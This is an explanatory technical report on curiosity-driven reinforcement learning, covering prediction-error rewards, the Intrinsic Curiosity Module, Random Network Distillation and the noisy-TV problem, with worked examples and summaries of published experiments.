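# Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning agents and degenerate novelty seeking

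## What a curiosity reward is and what it is meant to measure

Curiosity-driven reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training software agents and robots. The agent earns points for encountering things that are surprising, new or informative to it, whether or not they help with any task. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s, mostly to get learning programs to explore places where no other reward would lead them. The agent computes the points itself, using a formula that serves as a proxy for learning about the world, which is much harder to define. The points may not match how much the agent learns. With some formulas, an agent can collect points indefinitely from a screen of random pictures, where there is nothing to learn.

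### The learning loop, and why rare rewards break it

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation (the picture on a game screen, say), chooses an action (jump, move left), and receives the next observation and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. Training adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

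The agent's objective is the total reward it can expect over time, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value, so the agent can do better by skipping a small reward now to reach a larger one later.

This depends on the agent occasionally reaching a reward. If it never does, no action looks better than any other. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, show how severe this problem can be with a toy example called the blind cliff walk. The agent starts at one end of a row of N positions, and the only reward is at the other end. At each step it can either move forward or fall off the cliff, which returns it to the start. An agent acting at random needs on the order of 2^N steps to reach the reward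 once, which is about a thousand steps for 10 positions and about a million for 20.

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure in a series of underground rooms, poses the same kind of problem. To get the first key, the player must go down a ladder, along a rope, down another ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. The chance of doing all this by accident is the product of the chances of each part, and Salimans and Chen put it at roughly one success in half a million random steps. DQN, the program that made deep reinforcement learning famous on Atari games, scored 0 after 200 million frames of play, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Salimans and Chen started their agent next to the key and then gradually moved the starting point back along a recording of a human player. Their agent scored 74,500, but the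 method needs somebody who has already solved the game.

These results come from old games, but the same difficulty arises in training language models, where the usual reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Common training methods compare several attempts at one question and reinforce the better ones. If every attempt scores 0, none is better than the others and the model does not change. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps. More steps would not have helped, because the model could not do the task at all. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has better prospects but still needs many attempts. By the calculation in *Knapsack RL* (2025), it needs 100 on average before there is anything to learn from, and 229 for a 90% chance of it.

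Frequent extra rewards help only if pursuing them brings the learner closer to solving the task. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) asked a small language model to find a path through a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, a task it never solved by itself. Plain training failed, and so did three methods meant to help, two of which score the intermediate steps of an answer. Those scores depend on how often a step leads to success, so with no successes they were zero too. When the researchers used a more capable model to supply the step scores, about half were no longer zero, but the trained model still failed, and its answers often decayed into repeated characters. Mixing in easier networks with five branches of five nodes worked, but mixing in networks with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did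 not.

### A reward from inside the agent

Curiosity methods supply the missing signal from within. The extrinsic reward is the one that the task supplies, such as a game score. The intrinsic reward is one that the agent computes from its own observations and predictions. The standard recipe adds them together, as in Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*:

r = r_ext + β·r_int

The number β sets how much weight the curiosity reward gets. In a maze where r_ext is 0 everywhere except at the exit, r_int can still differ from one corridor to the next, so the agent has a signal to learn from long before it finds the exit. However, *Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) points out that adding the two rewards makes it harder to work out which earlier actions deserve credit for success at the task, because the agent is learning from a mixture of two signals.

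Designers can also leave out the task reward. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, did this in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games, and used the game score only to evaluate the agents. In most games the score still went up. In a few, the curious agent did worse than one pressing buttons at random, which can happen because an intrinsic reward is not tied to any particular task.

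The word "intrinsic" comes from psychology. In *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) give the example of a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, which is intrinsic motivation, and a classmate who does it for the grade, which is extrinsic. They add that hunger arises inside the body, but an agent that looks for food because of hunger is still extrinsically motivated. Following earlier work by Oudeyer and Kaplan, they call an activity intrinsically motivating when its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information with one another, whatever those pieces mean. The result of that comparison changes with experience. A door that leads to treasure gives the same extrinsic reward on every visit, but the intrinsic reward for opening it may have fallen to zero by the hundredth.

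The formula uses only how observations relate to earlier observations and predictions, whatever those observations mean. The same formula can therefore work in a maze, a video game or a robot arm without an expert to adapt it, but it also contains nothing about locked doors or static.

### Predictions and two kinds of uncertainty

The agent's predictions come from its world model, which takes the current observation and an action and assigns probabilities to what the agent will observe next. If the action is flipping a working light switch, a trained world model might assign 99% probability to "the light comes on". Not every reinforcement learning agent has a world model, since an agent can learn a policy by trial and error without predicting observations, but most curiosity rewards need some predictor.

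Entropy measures how unpredictable an outcome is. An outcome of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits, so a rare outcome carries more bits than a common one. Entropy is the average number of bits over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. With 256 equally likely outcomes the entropy is 8 bits, because it takes eight yes-or-no questions to single one out.

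An agent cannot tell from entropy alone whether more data would reduce its uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much data the agent collects. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates both with an unfamiliar coin. You do not know whether the coin is fair, but a thousand flips would more or less settle that, so this uncertainty is epistemic. If the coin is fair, your uncertainty about how the next flip will land is aleatoric, because you would be just as unsure after the thousand flips.

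A curiosity reward should draw the agent towards epistemic uncertainty, which comes from ignorance, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness. It is difficult for the agent to tell the two apart, and whether an uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the model used. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) illustrates this with a coin toss. Somebody who knew the coin's full physical state could predict how it lands better than chance, so for that person part of the apparent randomness was ignorance.

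### What "understanding" means here

*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes the model in a reinforcement learning system as something that "represents the agent's understanding of the environment". This report uses "understanding" more narrowly, to mean having a model that predicts new cases and supports action, not just a record of past observations. Suppose two agents have each watched forty different keys open a lock. One has stored a list of the keys, while the other has worked out which notch lifts the pin. They do equally well on those forty keys, but only the second can predict whether a new key will work or design one that does.

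This is also why no formula measures understanding directly. An intrinsic reward has to be computed from what the agent has already observed and predicted, which doesn't include the new cases. The agent could set aside some observations as a test, but these would still come from places it has already been. Researchers who study world models from outside have an easier job because they can choose the tests, while an exploring agent has no one to do this for it. For example, AutumnBench, the benchmark in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), evaluates a learned model on three types of task.

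*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure, epiplexity, intended to separate the structure in data from the randomness. A file of randomly generated passwords and a photograph with its pixels shuffled both have high entropy, but a learner can extract almost nothing reusable from either. A photograph of an animal contains patterns that help with other photographs. Epiplexity is roughly the amount of information that ends up in the model itself when a learner with limited computing power compresses the data as well as it can. This is closer to measuring understanding than entropy is. Finzi and colleagues stress that it does not guarantee success on any particular new task, since a learner may extract a great deal of structure that is irrelevant to that task. Which structure is useful depends on the task, so it cannot be determined from the data alone.

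### Five devices

We can compare the formulas using a small example. An agent is in a room with five devices. Each has one button, which the agent can press as often as it likes. At first, the agent knows each device's type and the odds given below, but not the hidden details.

| Device | What a press shows | What the agent does not know at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | The lamp lights, every time | Nothing |
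| Television | One of 256 equally likely pictures, with a fresh draw at every press | The next picture, however often it has pressed |
| Puzzle box | A movement that follows one of 16 equally likely fixed rules; the first press reveals which | The rule |
| Cipher | One of 256 pictures, in an order that looks as random as the television's | The hidden 16-bit seed that determines the whole sequence |
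| Book | The next page, with one of 256 equally likely symbols that never changes | The symbol on every page it has not yet read |

Most people would say the puzzle box is the thing worth understanding. After one press, the agent knows which rule holds, so it can predict the results of future presses and use the box. It already fully understands the lamp. It has nothing to learn from the television because it knows the odds and seeing one picture doesn't help it predict the next, so all its uncertainty about the television is aleatoric.

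The uncertainty about the book is entirely epistemic, since reading a page permanently removes the uncertainty about that page. But the pages are unrelated, so an agent that has read the first thousand is no better at predicting the next than it was at the start. It has memorized many pages without understanding anything. A person might still want to memorize the book if the symbols happened to open a safe, but the reason would be to get into the safe.

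I expect people to disagree about the cipher. Anyone who knows the seed and the procedure can predict every picture to come, so there is something to find. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible seeds, too many for a person to try by hand but very few for a computer. To an agent that cannot carry out the search, the cipher's pictures are as unpredictable as the television's. Finzi and colleagues make the general point that, without the seed, no observer with realistic computing power can tell the output of a strong generator of this type from true randomness. Real ciphers use far longer seeds; 16 bits keeps the search feasible here. Whether the seed is worth the effort of finding it depends on whether anybody needs the pictures.

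In this report, degenerate novelty seeking means behaviour that scores highly on a curiosity reward while the agent learns little or nothing of use. An agent that learns nothing and also scores badly is just a poor explorer. Further training may fix that, but it makes the degenerate case worse because the agent gets better at what its reward measures. The best-known trap of this kind is a television. Burda and colleagues found a version of the problem when they gave an agent control over a source of randomness in its environment, and remarked that such an agent "can reward itself without making any actual progress".

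So each curiosity reward faces the same test in this room. Does it lead the agent to the puzzle box, or to the television?

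## Rewarding surprise

The oldest curiosity reward pays an agent for whatever its world model failed to predict. In the notation of Burda and colleagues, the reward for one step is

r = −log p(φ(x′) | x, a)

where x is the observation before the step, a is the action and x′ is the observation that follows. The function φ turns an observation into a list of numbers, its features, which can be the raw pixels or a much shorter description. The world model gives a probability p to each set of features that might come next, and the reward depends on the p of the one that did. With logarithms to base 2, the reward is the number of bits that the outcome carries.

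If φ leaves every picture as it is, the five devices pay as follows:

| Device | First press | Each later press |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Puzzle box | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Cipher, for an agent that cannot break it | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Book | 8 bits | 8 bits, as long as unread pages remain |

The television keeps producing reward even though the agent's model of it is perfect. Burda and colleagues give the general rule that when the world is random and the model is perfect, the expected reward equals the entropy of what happens next. By contrast, an agent that could search all the cipher's seeds would get a total of 16 bits of reward from the cipher, all in the first few presses.

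An agent that maximized this reward perfectly would never touch the puzzle box. With γ = 0.99, pressing the television's button forever yields a discounted return of 8 / (1 − 0.99) = 800 bits. Using the first press on the puzzle box and the rest on the television yields 4 + 0.99 × 800 = 796 bits. A real agent would probably press everything for a while, because its untrained model would make errors everywhere, but it would have little reason to go back to the box.

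For their experiments Burda and colleagues used a simpler form of the reward. The model outputs one prediction, f(x, a), and the reward is the squared distance between that prediction and what came:

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Squared prediction error is the same measure as −log p if the model's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width σ around its prediction, because −log p then equals ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. When real outcomes don't follow such a curve, the two can disagree badly. For example, a screen of 1,000 pixels might turn all black (0) or all white (1) on the toss of a coin. The best single prediction is 0.5 for every pixel, so each toss gives a squared-error reward of 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, although it carries only 1 bit. A patch of 8 pixels, each black or white at random, has 256 equally likely patterns and carries 8 bits, but its reward is only 8 × 0.25 = 2,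 so an agent rewarded for squared error would choose the flashing screen.

### Curiosity and boredom

The idea of rewarding prediction error goes back to Schmidhuber's *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers* (1991). The system has a controller, which chooses actions, and a world model, which predicts their results. Schmidhuber's *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991) summarizes how the two interact. The controller earns reward when the model's prediction is wrong, so it learns action sequences that lead to bad predictions. The model trains on those same situations and improves, so the reward shrinks and the controller turns to parts of the world that the model still predicts badly. Schmidhuber calls this "boredom", and it needs no separate mechanism.

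The implementation also gave the model an extra output that learned to predict the size of the model's own error. Because the controller's goal was to activate that output, the controller could head for places where the model was likely to make a mistake, before any mistake had happened.

Schmidhuber's *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) describes the arrangement as a game in which the model minimizes the prediction error that the controller maximizes. The model learns to predict the puzzle box after one press, so the controller gets no further reward from it. The television keeps rewarding the controller at every press because the model can't learn to predict what it will show.

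Schmidhuber identified the problem early, in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, which points out that in a world with randomness the controller will concentrate on the unpredictable parts, and proposes rewarding improvement in the model instead of error. In *Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (2006), he calls the original assumption, that a predictor with a high error will improve, an optimistic one. The assumption can also fail in a fully deterministic world if the predictor or its learning algorithm is too limited to reduce the error, as with the cipher.

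Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, make the difficulty exact with a standard result from statistics. The expected squared error of a prediction is a sum:

total error = noise + bias² + variance

Noise is the spread of the outcomes. Bias is the gap between the truth and what this kind of model would predict on average, over all the training data it might have received. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on which data the model received, and more data usually reduces it. A curious agent should therefore look for high variance, but it observes only the total error. The television's error is all noise, while the cipher's error is all bias if the agent always predicts the average picture.

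Boredom also requires a model that keeps learning. If the world model had fixed weights and no memory, the puzzle box would give a reward of 4 bits at every press, because the model's probability for what the agent saw would never rise above 1/16. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint about agents built on language models. They accept prediction error as one possible guide to where a model can improve, but they object that these agents usually work with fixed weights, so they vary their actions and gather text in their context without updating any lasting model of their surroundings.

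### Predicting only what the agent can affect

For a long time the reward was hard to use with images, because a model that predicts every pixel of the next frame makes errors everywhere, mostly about things that do not matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model will predict where each leaf goes, so an agent rewarded for errors in predicting pixels could keep earning reward indefinitely by watching a tree.

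They sort the causes of change in an agent's observations into things it can control, things it cannot control but that can affect it (such as a car with another driver), and things that do neither, such as the leaves. A good φ would keep the first two and drop the leaves. Their method for learning one is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which does the following at every step:

1. An encoder φ turns the frame before the action and the frame after it into 288 numbers each.
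2. An inverse model receives both sets of features and outputs a guess at which action the agent took between them. The error of this guess trains the inverse model and the encoder.
3. A forward model receives the features of the earlier frame and the actual action, and predicts the features of the later frame.
4. The squared error of the forward model, times a scaling factor, becomes the intrinsic reward.

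The two models train together on the loss (1 − β)·L_I + β·L_F, where L_I is the inverse model's error, L_F is the forward model's error and β is 0.2. The inverse model is essential because an encoder trained only to reduce L_F could encode every frame identically, which would make the forward model's prediction always right and the reward always zero. Training on L_I discourages this, since the inverse model can't recover the action from identical encodings.

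Training the encoder to help recover the agent's action should also make it ignore the leaves. Suppose the agent can move forward, move left, move right or stand still. If the walls shift to the right between two frames, that is good evidence that the agent moved left. The leaves shift too, but they would have done so whatever the agent did, so encoding their positions doesn't help identify the action. If the encoder leaves them out, the forward model doesn't have to predict them, and they don't add to its prediction error.

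This argument has two gaps. The training gives the encoder no reason to keep the leaves, but it does not penalize keeping them. And because another driver's car in the distance reveals nothing about the agent's last action, the training also gives the encoder little reason to keep the car, which Pathak and colleagues wanted to keep. Burda and colleagues note that the features may leave out important things that the agent cannot immediately affect.

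A more serious limit appears in the room of five devices, where the agent acts by pressing buttons. A changed picture on the television is evidence that the agent pressed the television's button. To use that evidence, the encoder has to distinguish one picture from another, so its features include information about the pictures, which the forward model fails to predict at every press. Mavor-Parker and colleagues say that this kind of curiosity fails on noise that the agent's own actions trigger, which Burda and colleagues showed with a television in a maze.

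Pathak and colleagues tested the other kind of noise, which the agent cannot influence. Their main environment was a nine-room maze in the 3-D shooting game Doom, where the only reward was for finding a vest. In one setup, the agent started about 270 steps from the vest by the best route, and white noise covered 40% of what it saw. The agent with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module still scored perfectly. A version that predicted pixels did much worse, although it had solved the same maze without the noise. When the researchers replaced the curiosity reward with random numbers, no agent reached the vest, so an arbitrary extra reward was not enough.

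When agents started about 350 steps from the goal, the full method got a perfect score in 66% of runs, while the pixel version and an agent with no curiosity reward never succeeded. The researchers ran each method three times, so 66% presumably means two runs.

An agent trained on *Super Mario Bros.* with surprise as its only reward learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to kill or dodge enemies. It got no further than a pit 38% of the way through. Jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses, and an agent that always falls in gets no signal that there is anything on the other side.

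The agent got worse when it trained on the third level with surprise as its only reward. Its policy from the first level covered an average distance of 319 there before this training and 98 after it. The agent had reached a point that it could not pass, and its model already predicted everything before that point. With almost no reward left, its policy slowly degraded. Unlike the television, which never stops producing surprise, the level stopped being surprising while most of it was still unseen.

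The module remains in use. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (2025) uses it, with the same β of 0.2, as one of the curiosity rewards in a study of simulated zebrafish.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

The three or four settings of the 2017 paper could have been lucky choices. Burda and colleagues' large-scale study tested the surprise reward more broadly, in 54 environments: the 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, a version of Pong in which the agent played both sides, two simulated robot tasks and two mazes.

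The researchers withheld the task reward and also hid from the agents when a game ended. The end of a game can reveal the goal. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that gets 1 point for every step it stays alive will reach a high score without any curiosity. In the study, losing the last life was treated like any other transition and took the agent from the current screen to the opening screen. The agents still learned to avoid losing that life, because the opening screen was the part of the game they had seen most often, so their models predicted it well and reaching it brought almost no reward.

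The researchers compared four choices of φ. They wanted features that are compact (short and easy to predict), sufficient (nothing important is missing) and stable (the features do not change during training), and no choice has all three for certain:

| Features | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | No | Yes | Yes |
| Random features, from a network that keeps its random starting weights | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
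| Autoencoder features, from a network that learns to compress and rebuild the picture | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse-dynamics features, as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Yes | Maybe | No |

Pixel features did badly everywhere. The autoencoder did well but was somewhat unstable, so the full Atari comparison used only random and inverse-dynamics features. Agents with inverse-dynamics features outscored an agent pressing buttons at random in 75% of the games, and agents with random features did so in 70%. Burda and colleagues also report figures of about 71% and 67% for most of the training period. Inverse-dynamics features beat random ones in only 55% of the games.

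The strong performance of random features is hard to reconcile with the theory behind the Intrinsic Curiosity Module. A random network has not learned what the agent controls, so it does not filter out irrelevant movement such as blowing leaves. If it does nearly as well as learned features, then either Atari games contain few such distractions or filtering them out was not the reason learned features worked. Burda and colleagues suggest that the games may be visually simpler than people assumed. Learned features did seem to help in *Super Mario Bros.* when an agent moved from a daytime level to a night level with different colours. The agent with inverse-dynamics features benefited from its earlier training, while the agent with random features did not.

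The agent did much better when more computing power let it train on 2,048 parallel copies of *Super Mario Bros.* instead of 128. It discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses, with surprise as its only reward. When one curious agent controlled both paddles in Pong, the rallies grew longer until they hit a limit of the emulator. The screen then cycled through random background colours, the game stopped responding, and the agent's policy broke down.

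### Why surprise goes with points in games

Burda and colleagues suggest that an agent that never sees the score may still raise it because of how games are designed. A good designer leads the player through a series of new situations and gives points along the way, so an agent that looks for new situations also picks up points without aiming for them. The researchers offer this explanation tentatively and did not test it experimentally.

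The agreement between surprise and score depends on where the games' designers put the points. The score had no influence on training in these experiments, so a different scoring rule would not have changed the agents' behaviour. (Games that display the score are an exception, because a changing number can itself produce surprise, and Burda and colleagues do not list hiding the score among their preprocessing steps.) For any game in which the curious agent beat the random one, somebody could write a rule that reverses the result, for instance by subtracting points where the game now adds them. If the designers' choices had nothing to do with surprise, we would expect the curious agent to win in about half of the 48 games, but it won in about 36.

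It is less clear that the designers award points for novelty in particular. In Breakout they do to some extent, because each brick the ball removes adds to the score and leaves a more complicated pattern, which is harder to predict. But merely surviving also earns a high score in Breakout, and the agents had a separate reason to survive, because dying sent them back to a familiar screen. Some of the 36 games may reward survival more than novelty. An experiment could separate the two by sending the agent to an unfamiliar screen after each death. If the scores collapsed, the original scores came mostly from survival.

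Some results fit the explanation badly. In ordinary Pong against the computer, the agent's games got longer while its score levelled off, and Burda and colleagues conclude that it was maximizing the number of bounces rather than trying to win. A four-legged robot learned something like walking, but it was free to walk in any direction, while the official reward was for progress along a track. In Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the curious agent did worse than random button-pressing. Burda and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for scores like these, which are that the points have little to do with exploration or that the agent explored badly. Because either reason could apply, a low score in any single game is only weak evidence against their explanation.

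Game designers also help curious agents by leaving out endless meaningless noise. Burda and colleagues did not see their agents get stuck on randomness in any of the games, and had to build the maze with the television to make it happen. The real world contains wind, running water and static, and nobody has arranged its useful discoveries to come one after another. Failure there also doesn't send the agent back to a dull opening screen. Burda and colleagues write that their agents will avoid death "only if it is boring", and the same applies to any other kind of damage. A kitchen robot trained on this reward would earn more reward for dropping a plate, which breaks differently every time, than for putting it back on its shelf.

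## The noisy-TV problem

A noisy TV is any source of endless, unpredictable observations from which an agent can learn nothing further. The name comes from a thought experiment about a television that jumps to a random channel whenever the agent takes a certain action. An agent rewarded for surprise has an incentive to keep watching, even if its world model improves.

### Why a perfect model does not help

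Suppose the world produces the next observation o′ with probability p(o′), and the agent's world model assigned it probability q(o′). The surprise is −log q(o′). Its average over what actually happens is

E[−log q(o′)] = −Σ p(o′) log q(o′)

= −Σ p(o′) log p(o′) + Σ p(o′) log [p(o′) / q(o′)]

In the second line, the first sum is the entropy of the event, which depends only on the world. The other sum, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero when q equals p. Training can shrink only the divergence, so with a perfect model the expected reward equals the entropy, and the agent gets the most reward by seeking the transitions with the highest entropy.

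The table below splits the surprise from each of the five devices into these two parts. The term p accounts for everything already fixed about a device, including the rule, the seed and the pages the agent has not seen.

| Device | Entropy | Model error at first press | Model error after many presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Television | 8 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
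| Puzzle box | 0 bits | 4 bits | 0 bits |
| Cipher, for an agent that cannot break it | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
| Book | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits on each new page |

The reward depends only on the total number of bits, so the agent gets the same reward from the television, the cipher and the book, which each provide 8 bits per press.

Hou and colleagues describe the noisy TV by splitting an observation in two:

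o′ = g(s′, a) + ε

Here s′ is the state after the step, a is the action, g is a fixed function and ε is random noise unrelated to how the world works. In a maze with a television, g would produce the walls and doors, and ε would produce the static. As ε gets larger, it accounts for more of the prediction error, so the reward depends more on the noise.

This formula simplifies the problem in two ways. It adds noise to a true view, whereas in the maze that Hou and colleagues built, a random photograph replaces the view. It also puts all the randomness into what the agent sees, though randomness can also change the state of the environment. A dice roll in a board game is as unpredictable as static, but it moves a piece, so a player who ignored it would lose track of the game. A good curiosity reward would let the agent look at the dice without rewarding it for rolling them for their own sake.

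### Four kinds of unpredictability

The trap does not require true randomness. Burda and colleagues point out that a poor learning algorithm, an overly simple model or missing information about the current state can cause exactly the same problem. "Noisy TV" can therefore refer to four different situations:

| What the agent cannot predict | Example | Would more data help? | Would a better model help? |
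|---|---|---|---|
| Noise that runs by itself | Static on a screen in one room | No | No |
| Noise that the agent triggers | A television with a remote control | No | No |
| A fixed rule that is too hard for the model | The cipher | Not by itself | Yes |
| Events that depend on something hidden | A moving ball, seen in a single frame | Not by itself | Only if earlier observations contain the missing information |

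Noise that the agent doesn't cause can trap it only if some places have more of it than others. Uniform noise adds the same average amount to the reward for every action, so it favours none of them. Some Atari experiments add randomness through "sticky actions", where the game sometimes ignores the player's new move and repeats the last one. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, note that this randomness doesn't depend on the agent's policy. The agent therefore can't trap itself by choosing actions that produce more of it, so a method can pass such a test and still fail when the environment contains a noisy TV.

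When an action triggers the noise, the agent can produce more of it at any time. If the agent also carries the screen, it doesn't have to stay in one place to do so.

Three of the cipher's pictures nearly always contain enough information to identify its seed. An agent that can't search through the seeds gains nothing from seeing a thousand more pictures, but a better search procedure would let it find the seed.

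In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) propose that the agent treat a rule that is too hard for its model as noise. The lowest error the model can reach includes error from whatever it is too limited to learn, and they argue that avoiding such material is an efficient use of finite capacity. This makes sense as long as the agent keeps the same model. If a larger model replaced it, an estimate of the lowest error made with the old model would steer the agent away from something it could now learn.

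When information is hidden, an agent often needs memory. A single frame of Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving, so the ball's next position looks uncertain. Burda and colleagues gave their models the last four frames, which is enough to work out the direction.

Memory does not always make a distraction predictable. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a curious warehouse robot distracted by another robot whose goal it does not understand. If the other robot's past movements reveal its goal, a model with memory can learn to predict what it will do next. But if the other robot receives orders by radio that keep changing, watching it for longer won't help, and the curious robot needs a receiver to predict its movements.

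### The television in the maze

Burda and colleagues tested the thought experiment directly in a 3-D maze of nine rooms, with the agent starting in the room farthest from the goal. The agent could move forwards, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Agents trained on this reward alone never found the goal, but agents that were also rewarded for surprise typically learned to reach it every time.

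The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically with both inverse-dynamics and random features. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

Burda and colleagues do not explain why some runs escaped. The goal reward probably helped, since these agents were not driven by curiosity alone. Suppose the goal gives a reward of 1 and is 100 steps away, reaching it ends the episode, and γ is 0.99. At the start, the goal is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. Changing channels forever is worth 100 times what each press adds to the reward, so it is worth more than the goal if a press adds more than 0.0037. Whether the agent should leave the television therefore depends heavily on β, the weight the designer gives to curiosity. Without a goal reward, the only alternatives to the television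 would be other surprises, most of which fade as the model learns.

### Why filtering fails when the agent holds the remote control

Inverse-dynamics features can leave out blowing leaves, but a new picture on the television is evidence that the agent changed the channel.

The encoder processes each frame separately, and a single frame doesn't show whether the channel has just changed. The encoder therefore can't record only that a change occurred. Its features must contain some information about the picture so that the network can compare the frames before and after the action.

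A small calculation shows what this does to the reward. Suppose the features sort the television's 256 pictures into k groups of equal size. The network misses a press when the new picture falls into the same group as the old one, which happens with probability 1/k. Meanwhile, the forward model can't predict the next group, so it faces log₂ k bits of surprise:

| Groups | Presses that the network misses | Surprise per press |
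|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 bits |
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit |
| 16 | 6% | 4 bits |
| 256 | 0.4% | 8 bits |

Training the encoder to identify actions favours more groups, and each doubling adds another bit of surprise.

Hou and colleagues measured how noise affects exploration in Mountain Car, a simulation of a car in a valley. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra control that, when set above zero, froze the car and replaced the true observation with random numbers. Coverage with inverse-dynamics features fell from 90.92% to 12.80%. With Random Network Distillation (RND), which rewards observations unlike those the agent has trained on, it fell from 45.5% to 28%.

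Some of this loss is unrelated to curiosity. If the extra control's range is centred on zero, an agent that set it at random would freeze its car about half the time. That could explain much of the drop for RND, but it seems unlikely to explain a fall from 91% to 13%.

### Noise in later experiments

Randomness in the world can trap RND because each new screen of static is unlike anything the agent has seen before. Researchers usually assumed it would not, since RND does not predict what will happen next. Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds, where one otherwise useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. RND explored well without the noise but poorly with it.

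*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a 3-D maze where they could turn, move forward or, at any point, watch a screen of white noise. They earned a reward for finding a red box. An agent without any curiosity reward scored 0.85. RND scored lower, as did a method that rewards disagreement between several models. The only curious agent to beat 0.85 was RND combined with a memory of earlier surprises, which scored 0.9. This method reduces the reward for surprises that the memory can reconstruct. Even for this agent, white noise gave the highest curiosity reward of the seven observations compared.

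In this maze, an agent with ordinary curiosity did worse than one with none. In the nine-room maze, the television slowed the curious agent, but it still did better than the agent without curiosity, which never found the goal. How much the television hurts performance therefore depends partly on how much the agent needs curiosity to reach the goal.

In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a much milder effect with noise that ran by itself. In one room of their four-room maze, the agent's observation included a number between 0 and 11 that changed at random at every step. In the other rooms, the number stayed at 0.

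The researchers compared two agents. One used PPO, a common training algorithm, with a reward for reaching the goal and an RND reward for curiosity. The other was a goal-conditioned agent that received no reward. The researchers gave it a target state, and it moved towards states that resembled the target in its learned representations.

Without noise, the goal-conditioned agent succeeded 98% of the time and PPO with RND 90%. With noise, these rates fell by about 8% and 11%, to roughly 90% and 80%. Success rates don't capture all of the distraction, because an agent can waste time in the noisy room and still reach the goal. Even after finding the goal, PPO with RND spent two to four times as much of each episode in that room as the goal-conditioned agent.

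That figure compares two methods, so it does not show how much longer RND stayed because of the noise. A curious agent would probably visit side rooms more often even without the noise.

Bastankhah and colleagues also divided the maze into cells and counted how many each agent visited. The maze had 121 cells without the noise. Counting each value of the random number as a different cell raised the total to 371, and all the extra cells were in the noisy room. PPO with RND visited 91% of the 371 cells, and the goal-conditioned agent visited 36%. Because the number changes by itself, an agent can reach new cells by standing still in the noisy room, so high coverage partly reflects time spent there.

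The effect may be mild because of the kind of noise. RND's network can soon learn a single number between 0 and 11, whereas a screen of static almost never repeats. Mavor-Parker and colleagues likewise suggest that RND and methods based on disagreement fail when the trap contains many new states. In their version of *Super Mario Bros.*, an extra action replaced the next game frame with a random image. The disagreement method did considerably worse with images of random pixels than with small photographs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attribute the greater distraction to the higher entropy of random pixels.

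### How often the trap appears by itself

Most of these results come from environments that researchers designed to fool curious agents, and Burda and colleagues saw no such trap in their unmodified games. Some exploration methods also cope well with added noise. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) describes an agent that visited every state in a 256 × 256 grid with a noisy region. The agent was therefore not trapped permanently, though it could have spent a long time in the noise.

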